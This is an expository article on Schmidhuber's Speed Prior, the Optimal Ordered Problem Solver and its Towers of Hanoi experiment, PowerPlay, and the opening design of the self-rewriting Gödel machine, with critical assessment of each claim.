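In Kt complexity, an extra bit of length offsets only a twofold speedup, so the 10-bit program scores better, with 20 against 25 for the 5-bit program. The Speed Prior penalizes length twice, because a longer program gets fewer steps in each phase and its output gets a smaller weight. Under M, which ignores time, the 5-bit program would have 32 times the weight of the 10-bit program.

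### GUESS

Like M(x), S(x) is the probability of an output that starts with x when coin tosses supply the program, but for S the coin also decides how long the machine may run. Schmidhuber calls this procedure GUESS:

1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, set the time limit t to $2^i$ steps.
2. Run the universal machine one step at a time, and stop if the number of steps so far exceeds t.
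3. Whenever the machine asks for another bit of its program, toss the coin to supply the bit and halve t.

Halving the limit divides the time equally between the two ways in which the program could continue.

The 10-bit program from the example shows that GUESS and FAST agree. The coin supplies the program's ten bits with probability $2^{-10}$. Ten halvings reduce the limit from $2^i$ to $2^{i-10}$ steps, so $i$ must be at least 20 for the program to finish. The first 19 tosses must therefore all be tails, which has probability $2^{-19}$. The product of the two probabilities is again $2^{-29}$.

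GUESS has an infinite average run time. A limit of $2^i$ steps has probability $2^{-i}$, so each possible value of $i$ adds 1 to the average limit, and there are infinitely many values. In Schmidhuber's later version, the procedure starts with a limit of one step and tosses the coin whenever it reaches the limit, doubling the limit on heads and ending the run on tails.

Schmidhuber had used almost the same procedure in the 1990s to train small neural networks. It generated programs in an assembler-like language, capped their run times, and used them to set a network's connection weights. It then tested the network on a few training examples. Schmidhuber reports that, on several toy problems, traditional training methods could not match the resulting networks' performance on a much larger set of new examples. Because the system searched for a program that passed a test, its success is only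 indirect evidence for S as a predictor.

### Calculating S

The main advantage of S over M is that a computer can calculate S to any desired accuracy, because the phases after phase k add at most $2^{-k}$ in total.

If S(x) is about $2^{-28}$, as in the example with two programs, 35 phases of FAST are enough to determine it to within 1 percent. That takes about $2^{36}$ steps, or 69 billion, by Schmidhuber's count. Filan and colleagues count every string of up to 35 bits as a program that FAST has to try, which makes the total 34 times larger. An ordinary computer can carry out either number of steps, but the number rises steeply for long strings that no program prints quickly.

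To predict the next bit, one calculates S(x0) and S(x1) in the same way and compares them. Schmidhuber named this method AS. Since AS is computable, Putnam's argument applies to it. But building the sequence that defeats AS requires running AS at every step, which takes at least as long as AS does. Under the postulate, that sequence is therefore already among the less probable ones.

### Why the fastest programs prevail

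Suppose that a program prints the first n bits of a sequence in at most f(n) steps, and let g(n) be any function that grows faster than f(n). Schmidhuber's main theorem about S is that, as n grows, the programs that need at least g(n) steps to print these bits contribute negligibly to S compared with those that need at most f(n).

The proof is short. A program that needs g(n) steps cannot print the n bits before phase $\log_2 g(n)$. The phases from that point on have a total weight of at most 2/g(n), so all the slow programs together contribute no more than this. The ℓ-bit program alone contributes at least $2^{-2\ell}/f(n)$. The ratio of slow to fast contributions is therefore at most

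$$2^{2\ell+1}\,\frac{f(n)}{g(n)}$$

which tends to zero.

However, the bound can take many bits to become small. For a 10-bit program that prints one bit per step, and competing programs that need at least $n^2$ steps, the bound is $2^{21}/n$, which falls to 1 percent only after about 210 million bits.

If two programs have both predicted every bit correctly, their relative weights under M never change, however slow one of them is. Under S, the slower program loses weight relative to the faster one. This is reasonable if the postulate is true, but if the data come from the slower program, S cannot correct the disadvantage until the faster program makes an error.

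Schmidhuber concludes that, for long sequences, the best prediction is the continuation y for which the whole string xy has the smallest Kt complexity.

### What Schmidhuber proved about prediction

Schmidhuber derived a bound on prediction loss for S from dominance, as is done for M. If the data come from a process that follows the postulate but runs inefficiently, or on a different machine from the one that defines S, their distribution is some S′ instead of S. According to Schmidhuber, S dominates S′, so by Hutter's loss bound, a predictor that uses S has an expected loss not much greater than that of a predictor that knows S′.

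This result is reassuring only if one already believes that real data come from something like the Speed Prior. The corresponding theorem for M covers every source whose probabilities a program can compute. Filan and colleagues wrote in 2016 that nobody had proved a loss bound for S on data not drawn from such a prior, and then proved the first such bounds.

### Is anything random?

Solomonoff assumed that a program can compute the probabilities of the data. Schmidhuber makes the stronger assumption that a program computes the data themselves, with no element of chance. He argues that randomness is never a satisfactory explanation, because a random string by definition has no compact description.

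A fair coin shows why this assumption matters. Each sequence of n tosses has probability $2^{-n}$, and M assigns it at least a fixed fraction of that. S assigns a typical sequence only about $2^{-2n}$ or less, because the sequence has no program much shorter than n bits and S penalizes program length twice. After 100 tosses, this is smaller than the true probability by a factor of roughly $2^{100}$, and the factor keeps growing. S therefore does not dominate the coin's distribution, so Hutter's bound gives no useful guarantee. This does not show that S predicts random data badly, a question Filan and colleagues left open.

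Even in a fully deterministic universe, a predictor with limited time would have to treat much of its data as random, and Schmidhuber's guarantee does not cover such data. Coin tosses in such a universe would be part of the output of some short program, but that program would compute the entire universe, and an observer sees only a tiny part of the output. Schmidhuber illustrates a milder form of this problem with the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, 100, whose pattern is obvious in full but much less so if only 7, 19, 54 and 57 are visible. To predict a coin toss from the laws of physics, a program would have to simulate the world up to the toss and then locate the coin in it. S penalizes both the enormous run time and the additional bits needed to locate the coin.

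### The lifetime of the universe

Schmidhuber applied the Speed Prior to the whole universe. He adopted the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse's suggestion from the 1960s that a deterministic computation, perhaps on a grid of simple processors, produces everything that happens. If the history of the universe is a sample from the Speed Prior, some futures are much less likely than others. *The new AI is general and mathematically rigorous* (Schmidhuber, 2010) repeats these predictions almost unchanged.

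Under the Speed Prior, the probability that the universe will last $2^n$ times as long as it has so far is at most $2^{-n}$. The history up to now fits into some phase of FAST, and the chance that it continues into the next phase, which takes about twice as long, is at most one half. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, so the chance that it will reach about 14 trillion years is at most 1 in 1,024. Schmidhuber adds the condition that the universe's early states must not have been much harder to compute than later ones.

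The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had published a similar argument in 1993. If humans observe the universe at a random moment in its lifetime, the chance that they are in the first 1/N of that lifetime is 1/N. Gott's argument gives the same odds without assuming anything about computation.

In the standard model of cosmology, dark energy has a constant density and the universe expands forever. In 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, found evidence that dark energy may be weakening, but the evidence is not strong enough to count as a discovery. In some models with changing dark energy, the universe collapses within tens of billions of years, but in many others it does not. Current physics therefore does not particularly support the prediction, and Schmidhuber concedes that nobody can verify it.

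The rule would also have failed badly in the past. When the universe was one second old, it would have given a probability of about 1 in $4\times10^{17}$ that the universe would reach its present age. A defender can answer that no observers existed then to apply the rule, but this makes the probability depend on when observers can exist as well as on how much computation is needed.

### Beta decay and entangled particles

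Schmidhuber predicts that a pseudorandom generator, a short and fast program whose output only looks random, determines when each free neutron decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. Physicists regard the timing as truly random, but his assumptions rule this out because no finite program can print an endless random sequence and nothing else. If he is right, decays of widely separated neutrons could show a common pattern. He expects the same of measurements on entangled particles, whose results remain correlated at any distance.

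Nobody has found the pattern that Schmidhuber predicted in the timing of individual decays. Around 2009, some physicists claimed that decay rates vary with the Earth's distance from the Sun, but later measurements did not support this. Their claim was in any case about average rates, so it would not have confirmed his prediction.

Experiments on entangled particles restrict what kind of generator is possible. In 2015 three groups closed the main loopholes in tests of an inequality that the physicist John Bell had derived in 1964. Their results rule out theories in which each particle carries its own instructions and nothing travels faster than light, unless the instructions are correlated with the experimenters' choice of measurements. The results don't rule out Schmidhuber's prediction, because he allows for nonlocal patterns, which could connect distant events directly. In 2025 the US National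 Institute of Standards and Technology and the University of Colorado Boulder introduced CURBy, a public source of random numbers generated by a Bell test. CURBy also relies on the assumption that nothing travels faster than light, so a nonlocal generator could still be producing its numbers.

The prediction is therefore very hard to refute. The binary digits of π look random in every standard test, although a short program computes them, and a good generator in nature would be just as hard to recognize. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the prediction is verifiable but not necessarily falsifiable within any fixed period. He suggests that the lack of evidence may be due to a lack of interest, and cites a 1985 article by the physicists Erber and Putterman as one of the few attempts to find any. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, he had also raised the possibility that the universe's program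 prevents its inhabitants from discovering the generator, which would make the prediction impossible to test.

A related prediction is that algorithms that depend on truly random inputs from their environment will not scale well. This does not clearly follow from the Speed Prior. If the output of nature's pseudorandom generator looks random to physicists, it should be random enough for most algorithms too.

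### Quantum computers

The most testable prediction is that large-scale quantum computing will not work well. Describing the state of n quantum bits, or qubits, generally takes $2^n$ numbers, which for 300 qubits is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If an ordinary computer produces the universe and no shortcut exists, a large quantum computation would slow that computer down enormously, so S gives histories with such computations a very low probability.

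In the Serious Science lecture, Schmidhuber expects general-purpose quantum computers that could break cryptographic codes to fail, but he makes exceptions for machines that simulate quantum systems and for adiabatic quantum computers, which reach an answer by changing a physical system slowly. These exceptions are hard to justify. Simulating a large quantum system also appears to take exponential time on an ordinary computer, and an adiabatic machine can in theory do anything a general-purpose quantum computer can, with only a moderate loss of speed. Ordinary matter raises the same difficulty, since even a grain of salt contains far more than 300 interacting quantum particles.

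Progress since 2024 has gone against the prediction. In December 2024 Google presented Willow, a 105-qubit chip. The company reported that errors fell by about half each time it encoded a single unit of information in a larger grid of qubits, as large machines will require. Willow also took under five minutes to finish a benchmark calculation that Google estimated would take one of the fastest supercomputers $10^{25}$ years.

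This is not yet a refutation, because the benchmark has no practical use and a 105-qubit machine is not large-scale. Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated in May 2025 that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key, a common encryption standard, would take just under a million qubits and less than a week. If such a machine works, a defender of the Speed Prior would have to find a fast way to simulate it on an ordinary computer or measure run times on a quantum computer instead.

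## The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, 2002 to 2004

Schmidhuber released a report on the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, in July 2002, and the journal *Machine Learning* published the final version in 2004. OOPS extends Levin search from a single problem to a series of problems. It keeps each successful program in read-only memory, where later programs can run it or edit a copy. Adaptive Levin search also learned from earlier solutions, but this could slow down the next search. OOPS limits any such slowdown to a small, known factor.

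### Bias-optimality

A search through programs starts with a bias, a probability distribution P over the candidates. Schmidhuber calls a search n-bias-optimal if, within any total time $T_{\max}$, it solves every problem that has a solution p satisfying

$$t(p)\le\frac{P(p)\,T_{\max}}{n}$$

Here t(p) is the time it takes to create, run and test p. The search needs at most n times t(p)/P(p) steps. Suppose a program that solves the problem has a probability of one in a million and takes 100 steps to create, run and test. A search with n = 1, which Schmidhuber calls simply bias-optimal, finds this program or another solution within 100 million steps. An 8-bias-optimal search finds one within 800 million.

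Bias-optimality is a much stricter standard than asymptotic optimality. The crude search that Li and Vitányi describe is asymptotically optimal, but it is not n-bias-optimal for any reasonable value of n. Levin search is 4-bias-optimal by the bound given earlier.

However, bias-optimality is defined relative to a given P. If the only suitable program has a probability of $10^{-30}$, even a bias-optimal search may take $10^{30}$ times as long as that program takes to run. OOPS can therefore improve much on Levin search only when earlier solutions make later ones more probable.

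### The algorithm

Suppose that OOPS has solved tasks 1 to n − 1 and that the user wants one program for all tasks so far. For task n, the method is:

1. Set a time limit T = 2.
2. Spend up to T/2 on the last successful program and its extensions, which are longer programs that begin with it. Test them on task n only.
3. Spend up to T/2 on fresh programs, which can begin with any instruction. Test them on all tasks from 1 to n.
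4. If no program has passed, double T and go back to step 2.
5. Freeze the program that passed, by making its memory read-only, and move on to task n + 1.

Steps 2 and 3 both use Levin search. Fresh programs can still benefit from earlier work, because the language includes instructions for calling frozen programs and copying them into writable memory. A program of a few instructions can thus do what would otherwise require a very long one.

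Freezing a program does not make any other program less probable. A fresh program that calls frozen program 5 would have crashed when only four existed, but may work once the fifth exists. If the earlier solutions are useless, the main loss is the half of its time that OOPS spends on extensions.

When the user needs only a solution to the latest task, such as a shorter path through a maze than the best so far, step 3 tests fresh programs on that task alone.

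OOPS cannot determine whether a program it has found will solve every future task, so it keeps searching for alternatives. According to the 2004 paper, this search wastes at most three quarters of the time that remains. Half of the remaining time goes to fresh programs, and repeatedly doubling T can waste half of the rest.

### Why extensions keep solving the old tasks

Schmidhuber proves that in step 2, an extension that solves the new task cannot fail on an old one. The short proof depends on self-delimiting programs, which the computer runs while the search is still building them. The computer requests another instruction only when execution reaches the end of the existing code, and it stops as soon as it has solved the task.

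Let p be a frozen program that solves tasks 1 to n − 1, and let pq be an extension of p that solves task n. When the computer runs p on any of the earlier tasks, it solves the task and stops before it needs an instruction beyond the end of p. If it runs pq on the same task, it goes through the same steps and stops at the same point, without reading q. So pq solves tasks 1 to n. The same argument then applies to pq and task n + 1, and so on.

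The old program p must be in read-only memory, because a program that could overwrite it might behave differently on the old tasks. The proof does not cover fresh programs, so OOPS has to test them on all n tasks. The run times of these tests count towards the programs' share of the time, so a fresh start takes more time as the series grows.

### Try, the backtracking procedure

Levin search assumes a machine with unlimited memory. On a real computer, each program leaves changes in memory that the search must undo before it tests the next one. OOPS undoes these changes with a procedure called Try, which explores programs as a tree. Each branch is a prefix, the beginning of a possibly longer program.

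- Try runs the current prefix on all the tasks in rotation, one instruction at a time. Before it changes a memory cell for the first time, it saves the old value.
- It abandons the prefix after an error, or when the total run time on all tasks exceeds the prefix's probability times T.
- If execution reaches the end of the prefix, Try adds one of the possible next instructions and continues with the longer prefix. If that fails, it adds another instruction instead.
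- When no alternatives remain, Try restores the saved values and returns to the shorter prefix.

For example, suppose that T is a million steps and that the language has 73 equally likely instructions. Fresh programs get half of the time, so a prefix of one instruction can run for 6,849 steps, a prefix of two for 93 and a prefix of three for only one. When Try extends a prefix within a round, it doesn't repeat the prefix's steps, because their results are still in memory.

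Try needs complete control over memory, so the user typically has to write a new interpreter for the programming language. The user must also ensure that Try can interrupt and undo every instruction whose run time is unknown in advance. Such instructions can be large pieces of software, such as a theorem prover or a neural network.

### Changing the probabilities

OOPS also keeps the probabilities of the next instruction in memory, where a program prefix can change them. Try then explores the continuations of that prefix with the new probabilities, and restores the old ones when it backtracks. A program can therefore begin by improving the search for its own remaining instructions, which Schmidhuber calls metasearching. OOPS can search for a good way to change the probabilities, whereas adaptive Levin search used a fixed rule.

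In the experiments, programs changed instruction probabilities mainly through an instruction called boostq. Each of the 73 instructions starts with a weight of 1, and its probability is its weight divided by the total weight. Boostq takes the number of a frozen program and adds 73 to the weight of every instruction in it. Boosting a single instruction raises its probability from 1/73 to 74/146, or just over one half.

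### The factor of 8

A bias-optimal search would find a program p that needs k steps within k/P(p) steps. Schmidhuber gives a limit of 8k/P(p) for OOPS, which is the product of three factors of 2:

- Extensions and fresh programs each get only half of the time.
- The right time limit is unknown at the start, and finding it by repeated doubling costs time.
- Undoing changes to memory can take as long as making them.

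The figure for repeated doubling seems too low. As in the bound for Levin search, doubling can increase the search time by a factor of 4, which would make OOPS 16-bias-optimal. The difference matters little in practice. Schmidhuber expects the overheads of a real computer to increase the factor, though not beyond about 100.

### The Towers of Hanoi

*Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* (Schmidhuber, 2002) describes OOPS as the first general system to learn a solution to the Towers of Hanoi for any number of disks. The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg in order of size. The player must move all the disks to the third peg, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks.

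A short recursive procedure, one that calls itself, generates all these moves. To transfer n disks, it transfers the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then transfers the n − 1 disks onto it.

Earlier learning systems had solved only three disks (Charles Anderson in 1986) and five (Pat Langley in 1985). Jana Koehler of IBM Research told Schmidhuber that planning software on personal computers tended to fail beyond 15 disks. The comparison is uneven because the planners searched for the moves themselves, while OOPS searched for a program to generate them.

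Schmidhuber ran OOPS on a 1.5 GHz PC, using a language inspired by FORTH, in which programs keep their data on a stack. In the first attempt, OOPS had 71 instructions and no preparation. After a week it had not solved any case with more than three disks.

Schmidhuber then added two instructions and a series of 30 easier tasks. In task n, OOPS had to find a program that wrote k ones followed by k twos for every k up to n. Thirty Hanoi tasks followed, with task n covering all sizes up to n. The table shows the progress of the search.

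| Task | Total steps so far | Successful program |
|---|---|---|
| Ones and twos, n = 1 | 480,000 | 2 instructions |
| n = 2 | 10 million | Extension to 6 |
| n = 3 | 100 million | Extension to 11 |
| n = 4 | 2.85 billion | Extension to 19 |
| n = 5 | 3 billion | Extension to 26 |
| n = 6 | 30.7 billion | Fresh program of 5 |
| n = 7 to 30 | 19,590 more | Same program |
| Hanoi, 1 disk | 452 more | 1 instruction |
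| 2 disks | 260 billion | Fresh program of 8 |
| 3 disks | 541 billion | Fresh program of 10 |
| 4 to 30 disks | 679 billion | Same program |

OOPS solved the first five tasks with a patchwork program that it extended for each new task. At n = 6, it found a new program of five instructions before it found a fifth extension. The new program writes a 1, calls itself with n − 1, and then writes a 2, so it works for any n. OOPS found this program after about 0.3 days and the general Hanoi program about three days later.

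The run took four days. OOPS tested 93,994,568,009 prefixes and executed fewer than four instructions per prefix on average. The finished Hanoi program took 33 billion steps to solve the largest puzzle, which had 30 disks, and the entire run took only about 20 times as long.

### How much OOPS learned

The general Hanoi program is

c3 dec boostq defnp c4 calltp c3 c5 calltp endnp

The last seven instructions solve the puzzle. Defnp starts a recursive procedure, calltp makes it call itself, and endnp completes and runs it. The instructions c3, c4 and c5 put the numbers 3, 4 and 5 on the stack, where they serve as instruction numbers. In Schmidhuber's full instruction list, printed in 2002, instruction 3 moves a disk, 4 swaps the spare and destination pegs, and 5 swaps the source and spare pegs.

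The first three instructions use what OOPS had learned. The instructions c3 and dec calculate 3 − 1 = 2, and boostq then raises the probability of every instruction in frozen program 2, the general solution for ones and twos. Three of the boosted instructions, defnp, calltp and endnp, are also useful for Hanoi.

Schmidhuber had already boosted six instructions by hand before the Hanoi tasks: c3, c4, c5, dec, boostq and by2, which doubles a number. The total weight was therefore 7 × 73 = 511, and each boosted instruction had a probability of 74/511. The learned boost added five more instructions and raised the total to 12 × 73 = 876. All seven remaining instructions of the program were now among the boosted ones, so the probability of the whole program was

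$$\left(\frac{74}{511}\right)^3\left(\frac{74}{876}\right)^7\approx 9.3\times10^{-11}$$

Without the learned boost, OOPS would have had to find the last seven instructions directly. Only c3, c4 and c5 would have had a boosted weight, which gives

$$\left(\frac{74}{511}\right)^3\left(\frac{1}{511}\right)^4\approx 4.5\times10^{-14}$$

The ratio is about 2,090, roughly twice the speed-up of "1000 or so" that Schmidhuber reports. His figure matches a comparison with no boosts, in which the seven instructions have a probability of $(1/73)^7$, or about $9\times10^{-14}$. Without the speed-up, the search would have taken years instead of days on either comparison.

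Both figures come from calculation. The only direct comparison is with the failed first attempt, which used slightly different instructions and which Schmidhuber stopped after a week. That result is consistent with a speed-up of 1,000 but doesn't establish how large the speed-up was.

### How much Schmidhuber supplied

The learned boost would not have helped without the boosts set by hand. If all 73 instructions had started with equal weight, the same arithmetic gives the ten-instruction program a probability of about $2.5\times10^{-17}$. The seven instructions alone would have been about 3,600 times as probable, so reusing the earlier solution in this way would have given OOPS no advantage. Schmidhuber's choices also explain why the program computes 2 as 3 − 1. The instruction c2 would have produced 2 directly, but he had removed its boost after the first 30 tasks, which made "c3 dec" about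 ten times as probable as c2.

Defnp, calltp and endnp contributed far more. Schmidhuber wrote them in advance for recursive procedures that work on ever smaller values of n. They contain the code to stop at n = 0, subtract 1 from n and copy the inputs for the next call. Without them, the seven-instruction program would expand to about 39 basic instructions, and its probability would be around $10^{-72}$ if all 70 instructions were equally likely. A shorter version may exist, but it would have to be far more probable for OOPS to find it.

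Schmidhuber also helped by giving the lowest numbers to the instructions for the two puzzles, so that programs could produce these numbers easily. If moving a disk had been instruction 50 instead of 3, a program could have produced the 50 with "c5 by2 c5 mul", where mul multiplies two numbers. Replacing a single c3 with this sequence would have made the Hanoi program about 120,000 times less probable.

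Schmidhuber also chose the preparatory tasks, after the first attempt had failed, to teach OOPS about recursion. They took less than 5 percent of the total time, so they were well worth including. But to choose them, he had to know that recursion would help with Hanoi. The search for the general solution to the ones and twos, by contrast, did not benefit at all from the tasks before it.

Schmidhuber acknowledges most of this. He describes the hand-chosen settings as a substantial bias and says the experiment is meant to illustrate how OOPS works. He also calculates that restricting the language to the seven instructions in the second part of the program would raise that part's probability to $(1/7)^7$, or about one in 800,000. OOPS could then solve the ten-disk problem in under an hour with no preparation, but the language would no longer be universal. The experiment is good evidence that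 OOPS can reuse what it has found, but it provides little evidence of how often OOPS would find something worth reusing in a language that nobody had prepared for the task.

### Limits of OOPS

OOPS needs an environment that it can reset. Try can restore the memory of a simulation, but it cannot undo a physical robot's fall or repair a vase the robot has broken. Without exact resets, OOPS loses part of its theoretical basis.

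OOPS does not invent easier tasks for itself. If it has only one hard problem, it freezes no programs until it has solved that problem, so it has no advantage over Levin search. A badly chosen series of tasks can take longer to solve than the final task alone. OOPS also does not predict future tasks or prepare for them.

Old code becomes harder to find as the collection grows. To use a frozen program, a new program must calculate its number, and larger numbers generally take more instructions. Frozen program 2 took only two, "c3 dec", but Schmidhuber's sample routine for the number 999 uses eleven. He therefore expects many frozen programs to be about how to find and use other frozen programs. The Hanoi experiment was too small to test this.

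Physics also limits how far one task can be from the next. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the Sun, working at the limits of physics, could within a minute find a new 200-bit program that runs for $10^{20}$ steps. Finding such a program of 300 bits would take centuries. Two hundred bits is only 25 characters of text, so even an ideal computer would need a teacher, or some other source of tasks, to keep each new task close to the last.

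### The no-free-lunch theorems

One objection is that earlier solutions should not help. David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorems, published in 1997, show that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Likewise, most pairs of programs have nothing in common, so knowing one does not help find the other.

Schmidhuber replies that these theorems assume a finite set of problems that are all equally likely. No such uniform distribution exists for an infinite set, and the problems people want to solve are usually related. Teachers set exercises of increasing difficulty, and in optimization the next task is often to improve on the last result. This is a convincing defence of learning in general, but it doesn't show that any particular series of tasks is suitable. OOPS guarantees only that an unsuitable collection of old programs will do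 limited harm.

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) provides a measure of the benefit. In a universal search guided by a trained model, shortening a solution's description by one bit doubles the speed at which the search finds it. The logarithm of the total speed-up is the amount of information that past data provide about the new solution. By this measure, the learned boost in the Hanoi experiment was about 11 bits.

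### A simulated robot and self-invented tasks

In 2004 Schmidhuber, Viktor Zhumatiy and Matteo Gagliolo applied OOPS to a simulated snake robot. A simulation can be reset exactly, as OOPS requires, but it makes testing slower. Instructions that only assemble a program run quickly, while an instruction such as "stretch the arm until it touches something" may take many steps of simulated physics. OOPS has to balance the two, because both use up the program's share of the time.

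Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed a way for a system to set its own tasks. PowerPlay searches for pairs, each made up of a new task and a change to the current problem solver. It accepts the first pair for which it can demonstrate that:

- the old solver cannot solve the new task;
- the modified solver can;
- the modified solver can still solve every earlier task.

It then starts again with the modified solver. One version searches with OOPS, so pairs that have short descriptions and are quick to check tend to come first.

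Schmidhuber argues that searching for a task and its solution together can be easier than searching for a solution alone, because the system can choose a simple task just beyond its present abilities. The first task might be to copy an input to the output. Once the solver can do that for any input, similar tasks no longer qualify. A new task can also be to solve an old one with less time or memory, and the user can set a minimum improvement to prevent an endless series of tiny gains.

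Checking the old tasks may take much longer than finding the new one. PowerPlay can shorten this check by dividing the solver into modules and testing only the skills that a change could affect.

PowerPlay needs no teacher, but it also lacks a teacher's knowledge of where the tasks should lead. Schmidhuber chose the ones and twos because they might help with Hanoi, whereas PowerPlay tends to select whatever is new and easy to find. None of its three conditions favours skills that a user will need later. Schmidhuber hopes that the skills it learns will be useful for outside tasks, an idea inspired by the way children learn through play.

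### Hanoi again, and program search with language models

A 2026 project, *oops-towers-of-hanoi*, solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in about 30 milliseconds with a simplified version of OOPS. Its language has four instructions: move a disk, swap the destination and spare pegs, swap the source and spare pegs, and call the last frozen program. At three disks, the search finds a six-instruction program after testing 3,232 candidates. The program swaps two pegs, calls the previous solution, swaps them back, moves a disk, swaps two others and calls the previous solution again. The same six instructions work for every larger puzzle, and the project checked this up to 15 disks.

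The project leaves out extensions and adjustable probabilities, so it does not replicate the 2002 experiment. Its call instruction also restores the order of the pegs automatically, which removes much of the difficulty. With four instructions to choose from, there are only 5,460 programs of six instructions or fewer, so the search could hardly fail. The project does illustrate the value of frozen programs. It estimates that without them, a solution for three disks would take about 21 instructions, which means more than four trillion candidates, though it has not run that comparison.

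Program search today usually uses a language model to propose candidates. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes the standard method: a search algorithm selects earlier programs from an archive, a language model writes a new program based on them, and an evaluator runs and scores it. The archive has a similar role to OOPS's frozen programs, and the model's training replaces the hand-chosen bias. *AgentDiscover* also lets a coding agent plan the search. OOPS allowed something similar by letting a program's prefix change the probabilities of its continuation, but it also guaranteed every program a share of the time in proportion to its probability, a guarantee that is missing when a language model keeps proposing variations on a poor idea.

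*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) tested this kind of search on ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. With one attempt per puzzle, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a correct program for 20.75 percent of them and GPT-4.1 for 8 percent. Repeated sampling and refinement greatly improved the results of the models that used them, but the gains typically grew with the logarithm of computing time, up to a ceiling set by the underlying model. OOPS has no such ceiling, because its language can express any program. But its gains are similarly slow, since doubling the search time only lets it reach programs that are half as probable.

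## The Gödel machine, 2003 to 2006

OOPS works only on problems whose solutions it can test quickly. An agent that must maximize its lifetime reward has no such test, because fully trying out one way of behaving would take its whole life. In a September 2003 report, Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which replaces the test with a proof. The machine runs an ordinary problem solver while searching for a proof that some change to its own code will increase its future reward. When it finds one, it makes the change. Schmidhuber revised the report several times up to December 2006 and later published a journal version, *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009).

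The name refers to the formula Kurt Gödel constructed in 1931, which states that it has no proof. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) calls the Gödel machine the strictest mathematical version of recursive self-improvement, in which a system also improves its ability to improve.

### The parts

A Gödel machine runs once, for T cycles, where T may or may not be known in advance. In each cycle its hardware performs one elementary operation. Its entire memory is a bit string s, whose content in cycle t is s(t). The string includes a clock, the latest input from the environment, the output to the environment and the software p.

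In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, divides the software into three parts. The solver interacts with the environment and can be any existing method, such as a standard algorithm for learning from rewards. The searcher looks for proofs. A scheduler divides the time between them.

The searcher tests proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. A proof technique can read the whole memory, including the code of the solver and the searcher, but at first it can write only to a small reserved area. Three variables in that area matter most:

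- *proof* holds the proof that the current technique has written so far.
- *switchprog* holds a program that would change the machine.
- *switchbit* is normally 0. Setting it to 1 starts the transfer of control to *switchprog*, which nothing can then stop.

Once *switchprog* is running, it can overwrite all of the software, including the searcher, the scheduler and the rules for checking proofs. The only things it cannot overwrite are variables that the hardware controls, such as the clock and the inputs.

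### The axioms

The searcher starts from axioms, statements that it may use without proof. They fall into six groups:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory. One might state that the address of the next instruction goes up by 1 unless the program jumps elsewhere.
- Reward axioms state what each computation or action costs and which inputs count as reward. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
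- Environment axioms describe what the designer knows about the outside world. This may be very little, such as that some program can compute its probabilities, or it may be a complete description.
- Uncertainty axioms are the usual rules of arithmetic, probability and statistics.
- Initial-state axioms describe the memory in the first cycle, including the software.
- Utility axioms define the goal.

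The goal is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each state of the machine and its environment. Schmidhuber's standard choice is the expected reward from now until the end of life:

$$u(s,Env)=E_\mu\Bigl[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\;s,Env\Bigr]$$

Here Env is the state of the environment, r(τ) is the reward in cycle τ, and $E_\mu$ is the average over possible futures under the probability distribution μ in the environment axioms. A designer can choose a different goal, such as maximizing the worst-case reward.

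One of Schmidhuber's examples combines the Gödel machine with the Speed Prior. A robot needs at least a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden depots in an unknown landscape. It earns reward for as long as it survives. Under its environment axioms, the landscape's reactions are sampled from the Speed Prior, so a program can calculate near-optimal predictions of them.

### How a program can contain its own description

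The initial-state axioms describe the software that contains them. This seems to require a description that includes a description of itself, and so on without end. The following English instruction avoids the problem:

> Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the quotation marks. The quoted part describes only the unquoted part. The reader gets the complete text by using the quoted part twice, first without quotation marks and then with them.

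Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 implies that any program can be written to obtain its own complete code and calculate with it. Zhang and colleagues compare this with John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s. Von Neumann's machine has a body and a tape that describes the body. The body builds a new body by following the tape and then copies the tape.

The axioms describing the Gödel machine's initial memory have to take the form of a rule. An axiom such as "bit 7 of the initial memory was 0" takes far more than one bit to write down, so a list with one such axiom for every bit would not fit in that memory. A short routine that fits in the memory can instead look up or reconstruct any bit on request. Schmidhuber adds that many useful proofs don't need a complete description of the initial state.

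### The six proof instructions

Proof techniques can use ordinary programming instructions for their own calculations, but only six instructions affect the proof or the decision to switch.

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| get-axiom(n) | Adds axiom number n to the proof |
| apply-rule(k, m, n) | Applies inference rule k to theorems m and n and adds the result |
| delete-theorem(m) | Removes theorem m to free memory |
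| set-switchprog(m, n) | Copies bits m to n of the reserved area into *switchprog* |
| state2theorem(m, n) | Turns the present content of bits m to n of the memory into a theorem |
| check() | Looks for a finished target theorem and, if there is one, starts the switch |

For example, apply-rule can add "B" given "A" and "if A then B". If the rule does not apply, the technique stops. Instructions can only add lines that follow from the axioms or from an observation, so the machine never has to verify a proof afterward.

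The instruction state2theorem lets the machine use facts without deriving them. Letting a calculation run and reading the result is usually quicker than deriving it cycle by cycle from the axioms and the initial state, which a technique could do in principle. The instruction also makes the environment's inputs available for proofs. In Schmidhuber's example, a technique calls state2theorem for bits 6 to 9 in cycle 7,770,000 and obtains the theorem that these bits were 1001 in cycle 7,775,555. The instruction needs the 5,555 cycles in between to check the bits and read the clock.

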